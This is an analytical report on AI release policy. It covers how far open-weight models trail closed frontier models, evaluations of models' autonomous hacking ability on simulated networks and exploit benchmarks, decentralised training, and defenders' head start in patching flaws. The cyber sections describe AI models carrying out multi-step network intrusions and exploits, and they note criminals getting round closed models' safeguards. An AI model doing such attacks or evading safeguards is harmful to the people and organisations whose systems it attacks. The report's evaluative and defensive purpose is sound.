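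Commey chose a range for each input and spread the points evenly through the resulting space, so these percentages count every combination equally, however likely it is, and are not probabilities. If he had allowed for more opportunistic misuse, controlled access would have come out best at more points, with no change in the real world. He tested this by narrowing and widening all the ranges. Controlled access came out best at 7.7 per cent of the points with narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with wide ones, just behind publication with safeguards at 33.4 per cent. Minimally restricted publication rose from 0.5 to 10.6 per cent.

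The way the winner changes is more informative than the totals. Controlled access wins at 2.5 per cent of points in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. Its share changes less with the speed of adversaries, falling from 25.3 per cent with the slowest to 12.9 per cent with the fastest. The size of the benefits from openness also matters a great deal. Arguing only about whether China or a criminal gang will get the capability anyway therefore leaves out factors that could decide the matter.

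Some of the wins are also very close. Of the 642 points the defender-first window won, it won 118 by less than 0.01, compared with a typical margin of 0.227. Some of these windows last only a few days, which makes the policy almost the same as immediate publication. Commey also fixed the order in which the three more open policies benefit users and varied only the size of their advantage over control, so a reader who disputes that order can't rely on the shares.

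Commey says nobody has yet measured several of the model's inputs, including how long adversaries take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to install a working protection, and how many new attackers a public release would create. Developers and governments could start recording these. He would also tie a defender-first release to concrete milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems, because passing a set date doesn't show that anyone is safer. A laboratory could then hold back its own weights until defenders were ready, but it couldn't make a rival wait.

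## How far open models trail the frontier, and whether the gap will last

Estimating what defenders can do during the lag requires knowing its length in months, which researchers work out by comparing test scores. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, which yaroslavvb counts as GLM-5.2's lag.

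By then GPT-5.4 was no longer the best closed model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, nine points above GLM-5.2. The 3.4 months is how long GLM-5.2's level of capability had already existed. Nobody can measure how long open developers would need to reach 60 until they get there.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest when a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better one appears. yaroslavvb measures it only on the release days of the 23 open models (out of 324) that beat every earlier one, so these figures are low points. They range from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

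### General capability

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average gap of four months and 8 points since January 2026. They call the gap slightly larger than before, though a one-month change is weak evidence of a trend.

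Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to close that gap. Open models may therefore be further behind the best closed model than an average lag of four months suggests.

Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below GPT-5's score from August 2025, and the top is about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. An average over several models is steadier but still rough.

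The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, found a longer general lag. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The measured gap depended heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 and most of the closed models scored between 95 and 99 per cent on three mathematics tests, so those tests can no longer reveal much of a gap. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

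A comparison of 17 benchmarks (standard tests) in the first half of 2026 gave similar results. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train models on similar problems. Both can raise closed models' scores too, but the wider gap on private questions suggests that they raise open models' scores more.

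The private tests have their own problems, both of which would exaggerate the gap. Researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. OpenAI has also had access to some of the questions in one important private test. But closed developers have more business customers to learn from, which could put them further ahead in ordinary work than on any test.

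These sources also disagree about the trend. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. In yaroslavvb's figures, the gap was largest in December 2024 and has mostly shrunk since. Whether open models are catching up in general capability therefore depends on which tests one trusts.

All these lags are for the best open models, which are too large to run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the performance of frontier models.

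### Cyber capability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test to measure how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

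The second kind is a long attack on a simulated network. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had found in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

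AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results may slightly understate their ability. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI couldn't tell from its July results how long open models would take to match those jumps.

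Early results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggested that open models might take a while to catch up. AISI and CAISI tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* includes results from ExploitBench, which takes 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

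The most serious attack in that test lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading American models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the institutes judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it access.

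They called their results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. They also switched off the American developers' outer safeguards, such as filters, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same help from those models. A separate test by the security company Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also found Kimi K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 but recorded no verified success on its hardest set of tasks.

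Only a few weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It judged the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber capability, which it built from about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of how well a model turns flaws into attacks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores on it:

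| Model | Month of release | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Best closed models in October 2026 | – | 171 |

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used this index to estimate the lag in its title. Epoch seems to count back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only about five months after GPT-5.4's release. Much of the apparent difference from AISI's estimate may therefore come from the date of measurement. Some of the scores also rest on only a few tests.

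GLM-5.3 nearly repeated April's jump within about four months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) go further and say that GLM-5.3 shares Mythos Preview's strong ability to build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in warnings about open models. Epoch scores GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, which supports a weaker version of their claim.

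In November the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, DeepSeek's open model achieved 73 per cent of the goals, while GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, achieved 81 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's. There the open model achieved 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's achieved 27. Counting goals may make the models look closer than they are, since an attack that fails at the last step may be useless to the attacker.

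On 1 December AISI published results for a simulated network called Zero Energy, which had much better defences and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router made the attack easier than AISI intended. Still, such a sharp difference between older and newer closed models makes an average lag a poor guide to when open models will manage a particular kind of attack.

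### Turning months into capability

A four-month lag matters more when AI is improving quickly. One way to account for this is to compare the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. If that length doubles every D months and open models trail by L months, frontier models can do tasks 2<sup>L/D</sup> times as long.

The research firm Lyptus found that the length of offensive cyber tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It also found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, so they could complete tasks about half as long. The table compares the 5.7-month doubling time with a faster one of four months.

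| Lag | Measured for | Frontier advantage if length doubles every 4 months | Frontier advantage if it doubles every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | General capability, to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | General capability, from January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson) | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 7 months | Cyber, July 2026, top of range (AISI) | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
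| 10 months | Cyber, most of 2025, top of range (AISI) | 5.7 times | 3.4 times |

If the length of task that AI models can do doubles every four months, and the best closed model can do a task that takes an expert ten hours, then an open model four months behind can do a five-hour task, and one seven months behind can do a task of about three hours. The gap could matter a great deal if a break-in takes eight hours of expert work, because neither open model could do the whole job. But an attacker can sometimes split a long job into shorter ones or do the hard parts by hand.

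Attackers can also make up some of the difference by paying for a model to process more tokens. Lyptus found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. That 3.4-fold increase equals the growth in task length over the seven-month lag at the faster pace.

Open models are often cheap enough to make using more tokens attractive. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But more tokens don't help every model. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

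### What could narrow the gap

Distillation can help open developers catch up quickly if they can get enough outputs from the stronger model. Two developers have been accused of it, though neither accusation has been established. In July Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry had already suggested that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

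If Kratsios is right, distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on hacking tests. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying Claude's answers would get few useful examples of attacks. Good filters on closed models would then keep open models further behind in hacking, where defenders need the lag.

GLM-5.3 suggests that this protection may not last. Z.ai said that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the later stage in which a developer trains an existing model on chosen tasks. A program can check automatically whether an attack on a test machine worked, so a developer can train a model to hack without copying anyone's answers. The new model also gained seven points on the Artificial Analysis index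 in two months. Its 60 points put it level with Kimi K3 and three behind Claude Opus 5, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. (That was a newer version of the index, so these scores aren't comparable with those from June.)

More efficient training also helps open developers. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing as training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much, though it calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after both and scored 148 on Epoch's general index, against 150 for GPT-5 and 147 for Grok 4. Pilz and colleagues argued that the leaders benefit from more efficient training as well, so it closes the gap only if the leaders' extra spending starts to bring smaller gains.

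A pause at the leading laboratories would also narrow the gap if open developers kept working. Suppose closed models would gain a dangerous capability in January and open models in July. If the closed developers pause for two months, they reach it in March, and the lag falls from six months to four. Attackers with open models still wait until July, but defenders have two fewer months to prepare with the closed model. A pause longer than the lag could let open models overtake closed ones.

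The effect of a pause would be smaller if open developers depended on distillation, because they would soon have no better model to copy and would slow down too. A pause would also not change the head start on capabilities that closed models already had when it began. If a laboratory stops releasing models but keeps training them, the lag behind its public models shrinks, but its actual lead does not.

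### What could widen it

The most obvious obstacle for open developers is access to computing capacity. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, where most of the strongest open models come from (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, so a developer that keeps the same share of a much smaller total falls further behind in absolute terms.

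Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier for two years. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia hardware, so some may have had better chips than export controls allow. If progress comes to depend more on very large training runs, a shortage of chips should hurt more than it has so far. Open developers might be able to get additional computing power by training across many separately owned computers.

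The gap could also widen if open developers stop publishing their models. Only a handful of companies produce the leading open models, and they can change their policies at any time. Alibaba publishes the weights of some models, but Epoch AI's table lists its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a developer may also hesitate to release a model that is good at hacking. If the three or four leading companies kept their best models private, the lag would start to grow immediately, even if their research continued as before.

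AI that speeds up its developers' own research might have a larger effect. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on Epoch's general index, five points above the previous record and higher than expected from the earlier trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contribution to research could accelerate progress, but they rightly treat Fable 5.2 as a single data point.

If such an acceleration did happen, the lag in months could stay the same while the gap in capability grew. For example, if the length of task that models can do started doubling every two months instead of every four, a seven-month lag would leave open models doing tasks about one-eleventh as long as the best closed models could, instead of about a third as long. Open developers can also use AI to speed up their research, whether their own models or rented closed ones. The leaders would pull away mainly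 if they kept their best research models to themselves.

Withholding a model makes it harder to distil. It also makes published estimates of the lag misleading, because outsiders can't test a model that a laboratory uses only in private.

A limited release means the lag starts on different dates for different defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, a little over four months before GLM-5.3 arrived. Other companies could buy GPT-5.5 from late April. It scored only three points lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index, but they had to work within OpenAI's safeguards.

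## Models trained across many separately owned computers

The open models closest to the frontier come from companies with large data centres. If those companies stopped publishing weights, scattered groups might still train a capable model by pooling their computers over the internet. Such groups have already trained several models, though none comes close to the best that Z.ai or Moonshot has released. Governments have a reason to watch these groups, because lawmakers usually write rules for powerful AI on the assumption that one identifiable company trains each model.

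### Why training needs fast links

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to change every weight so that the model would predict that text slightly better. When thousands of chips share a batch, they have to combine their results before any can start the next step. Chips in a data centre do this several times a second over direct cables, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

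Home internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across separately owned computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take over such connections. At 60 megabits a second, a typical upload speed, exchanging a 32-bit number for every weight would take about eight days. Training would require roughly 235,000 such exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

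A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, avoids most of the exchanges. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps on its own share of the data. It then sends the other sites the difference between its new weights and its starting weights. The sites average these differences, apply the average to the shared model, and begin again from the same point. In the original experiments, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

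Sites can also send much smaller messages. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that divided most of the model into blocks of 4,096 weights and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Each site kept a record of the changes it left out and added most of it to later messages, so small changes that kept recurring were eventually sent. The sites also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent every change at every step. They alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

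These methods waste some computing, because copies of the model trained separately at each site diverge, and averaging them loses some of what they learned. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight lowers the model's quality as much as cutting the computing by a third. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, training an equally good model would take about six times as much computing as in a single data centre.

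### One owner or many

People use "decentralised training" both for one company training a model across its own data centres and for many owners training one together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) recommends calling the first kind "distributed" because it still has a central coordinator.

A company can avoid the slow public internet by laying its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre and using ten gigawatts of power. The sites could exchange a full update in under a quarter of a second. Connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training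 between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Splitting training between sites helps the largest companies find enough electricity, but a regulator still has only one company to deal with.

Separate owners have to train over ordinary internet connections, with participants who come and go. They also have to check strangers' work if anyone can join. In the Covenant-72B run, a program called Gauntlet tested samples of the submitted updates to see how much each improved the model. If an update helped more with random text than with the text its sender was supposed to train on, the sender got a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor.

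### The runs so far

The table lists the main models trained from scratch across separately owned computers. A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The last column compares each run with xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

| Model and developer | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Share of Grok 4's computing |
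|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect, December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | about 1/8,000 |
| Consilience, Nous Research, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about 1/2,000 |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | about 1/20,000 |

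Covenant-72B appears to be the largest well-documented run up to December 2026. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. But the number of weights doesn't show how much computing a run used, and the company had only just begun a public retraining that outsiders could check. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan for a far larger model on the network that trained Covenant-72B. Nobody seems to have announced that the model is finished.

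At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, and an average of about 17 contributed to each update. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few people have at home. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent, and an early version of Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, about what random guessing would score.

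Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so Covenant-72B was more than two years behind an open model that itself trailed the frontier. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls the result impressive but "a long way from the frontier". Its training used about 160 chips at a time, whereas frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands.

The best company-made open models also used more computing. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 with a small fraction of the computing, but it still used about 12 times as much as Covenant-72B. Scattered groups therefore wouldn't need frontier amounts of computing to build a strong model, but they would need to use their computing as skilfully as Moonshot did.

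Pluralis-8B is much smaller but came closer to ordinary people training AI together. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained it for 40 days. Pluralis split the model between the machines, so none had to hold all of it. The developers also want to prevent participants from ever extracting the complete weights. If they succeed, a model could have many owners without being open-weight.

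The Marin project publishes its code, experiments and training logs while the work is going on, but it doesn't depend on hundreds of people lending their computers. Its largest run uses computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Open Athena planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about five times as much computing as training Covenant-72B did.

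### Adding training to an existing model

A group can avoid most of the work of training by starting from a model that a company has already published. In 2025, Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion weights, by improving Alibaba's QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

This kind of training works better over the internet, because a machine can make useful attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines generated attempts for INTELLECT-2, using four times as much computing as the machines that updated the weights. Later tests cited by Kryś and colleagues suggested that the finished model was worse than the one Prime Intellect started from, though nobody knows whether decentralised training was the cause.

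A group that starts from a company's existing model gets most of its own model's ability from the training done in the company's data centre, so the amount of computing the group used is a poor guide to how dangerous the model might be. If scattered groups learned to improve an existing model as much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, their models could be months behind the frontier instead of years.

### Whether these groups could catch up

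The largest decentralised runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or roughly 20 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Frontier training grew about five times a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year, and after t years it would be 1,000 × (5/20)<sup>t</sup>:

| Years after the end of 2025 | How many times larger frontier runs would be |
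|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 250 |
| 2 | 63 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 |

Epoch itself gives five and a half years, which would put the meeting point in the middle of 2031.

The known runs of 2026 fell well short of this trend. It implied a run of about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, twenty times Consilience's computing, and Covenant-72B used about a twelfth of that. If frontier training grew fivefold during the year, the gap widened to about 5,000 times instead of shrinking to 250. One year is a short test, and a single large run could change the result. But the growth since 2020 started from almost nothing, when a few more participants could multiply the total.

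Epoch doesn't expect slow connections to be the main obstacle. It estimates that INTELLECT-1's developers could have trained a model eight times larger by sending less precise numbers and only a quarter of the changes. The larger model should also have about eight times as much training data, so training it would take 64 times as much computing. Communicating while training continues could allow another fourfold increase in computing. Together these would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a thirtieth of Grok 4's. Epoch's view that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible therefore depends on further techniques that nobody has combined at that size. Ege Erdil, another Epoch researcher, had earlier told Transformer that frontier training on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

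Epoch thinks that gathering enough computers will be harder. The largest active network it found, which was training Covenant-72B, delivered about one three-hundredth of what a leading data centre could. Epoch compares such networks with two well-known precedents:

- Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers for simulations of proteins, had the most computing power of any such project. At its peak rate, a network could do about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4.
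- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, six times Grok 4's. If frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, it would pass that level in a little over a year.

Epoch concludes that decentralised networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times larger, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade. The top of that range assumes that they could attract as much investment as Bitcoin. According to Kryś and colleagues, the field's most prominent start-ups had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025, which is less than it costs to develop one leading model. Kryś and colleagues also point out that large companies can quickly adopt any useful method that these groups invent.

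### Rules that count computing

Some laws and proposals apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations in Anthropic's framework. Officials use computing as a rough guide to capability because they can estimate it before anyone tests the model. But such a threshold works only if someone is responsible for the training run and officials can find them.

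In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written for his newsletter Hyperdimensional before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball argued that such thresholds would fail. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small developers every year. If lawmakers raise it, they miss models that reach the same capability with less computing. A developer could also hide a training run's full size by spreading it over many sites. Ball said he didn't know whether training could work across data centres with different owners, and he thought a network of millions of home computers unlikely. Covenant-72B has since shown that training across separately owned computers works, at least for a model of modest ability.

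Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more concerned about who the developers will be. In April 2025, he wrote in *Import AI 409* that AI policy mostly assumes only a few organisations can gather enough computing power to train powerful models. He thought "loose federations of organizations" might join them if the federations' models proved useful. He also predicted a decentralised training run for a model with 70 to 100 billion weights by December 2025, and the finished Covenant-72B arrived three months after that date. He has since called decentralised training a "political technology" because it could let people outside the big companies take part in developing AI, according to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*.

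Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that such fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply enough computing power for a frontier model, even when they combined several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and businesses that rent out computing power already know who their largest customers are.

Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about frontier models. Their reply covers less of what scattered groups might do, because a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. A network as powerful as Folding@home could exceed Anthropic's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, but a loose group of volunteers would probably be exempt because it earns and spends too little.

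So far, even these projects have had somebody in charge. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B under its own name, and participants exchanged their updates through a commercial storage service run by Cloudflare. Kryś and colleagues knew of no training system in 2025 that worked without any central control, though some developers were trying to build one. If they succeed, a government might find nobody who could stop a training run or shut down a finished model running on the same kind of network.

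Kryś and colleagues nevertheless think intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays far behind the frontier and society can develop good enough defences. Models that scattered groups train from scratch trail the frontier by years, so they meet the first condition much more easily than companies' open models do. But every strong model that a company publishes gives these groups a better starting point, and a limit on large training runs would not apply to the smaller amount of training they add.

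## Whether defenders can prepare in time for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the best test so far of the claim that a lag and good defensive technology are enough, because defenders got a head start in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the first open model known to come close to it, followed a little under five months later. Until then, criminals had to use weaker open models or get round the safeguards on closed ones.

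### From finding a flaw to closing it

A flaw in a program stays useful to attackers until defenders have completed five steps:

1. Somebody finds the flaw.
2. An expert confirms that it is real and judges how serious it is.
3. The program's maintainers write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.
4. They distribute the patch to everyone who uses the program.
5. Each user installs it.

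AI has sped up finding flaws the most. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that several of its partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast within a month. AI can also help confirm a flaw and draft a patch, but maintainers still have to check that the patch doesn't break anything. AI helps least with installing patches. A hospital, for example, may have to test a patch on its own equipment and then find a time to switch that equipment off. Anthropic concluded that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, report and repair flaws.

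### What the models could do when defenders got them

The Last Ones, one of AISI's two simulated attacks, gives some idea of what defenders received. The model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both attacks. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly finished The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The best open models usually stopped well short of the end.

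The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-run company because, as AISI points out, it has no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. But many small organisations don't have anyone watching their networks at night either.

Defenders mainly wanted the models to find unknown flaws, which is a different skill. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that Anthropic has released too few details for outsiders to check its claims. If he is right, the partners' head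 start was smaller than it looked, because attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale.

### Who got access, and when

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describe how it widened access in stages. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the company opened the programme to critical infrastructure operators of any size in October.

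The table measures each group's head start to 28 August, when Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights ended.

| Group | Start of access | Head start before GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 initial Glasswing partners | 7 April | about 20 weeks |
| About 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and health care | 2 June | about 12 weeks |
| Business customers scanning their own code with Mythos 5 | 21 August | 1 week |
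| Regional hospitals and municipal utilities that pass vetting | 6 October | none |

The organisations with the most security staff got the longest head start, and many of those least able to prepare got none. That order has a good reason, because one repair by Microsoft protects millions of customers. Smaller organisations could also buy weaker closed models such as GPT-5.5. Still, a typical hospital had no access to Anthropic's best cyber model during the lag of almost five months.

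The open model GLM-5.3 also arrived sooner than some defenders might have planned for. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Two days later Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, estimated that open models were five to seven months behind the frontier (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). GLM-5.3 came less than three months after both statements, although it was slightly weaker than Mythos Preview and came from only one company.

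OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. According to ITPro, a related project called Patch the Planet helps more than 30 open-source projects, including the programming languages Go and Python, fix security flaws found in their code. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits, which the early stages of Glasswing mostly missed.

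### How much they repaired

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches, or about 7 per cent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because fewer than half of the partners in Anthropic's survey disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

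Outsiders can follow the open-source part more closely, because Anthropic publishes a dashboard and a ledger of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings and 217 repairs as of 2 November. By its count, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 repairs since September. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the debate.

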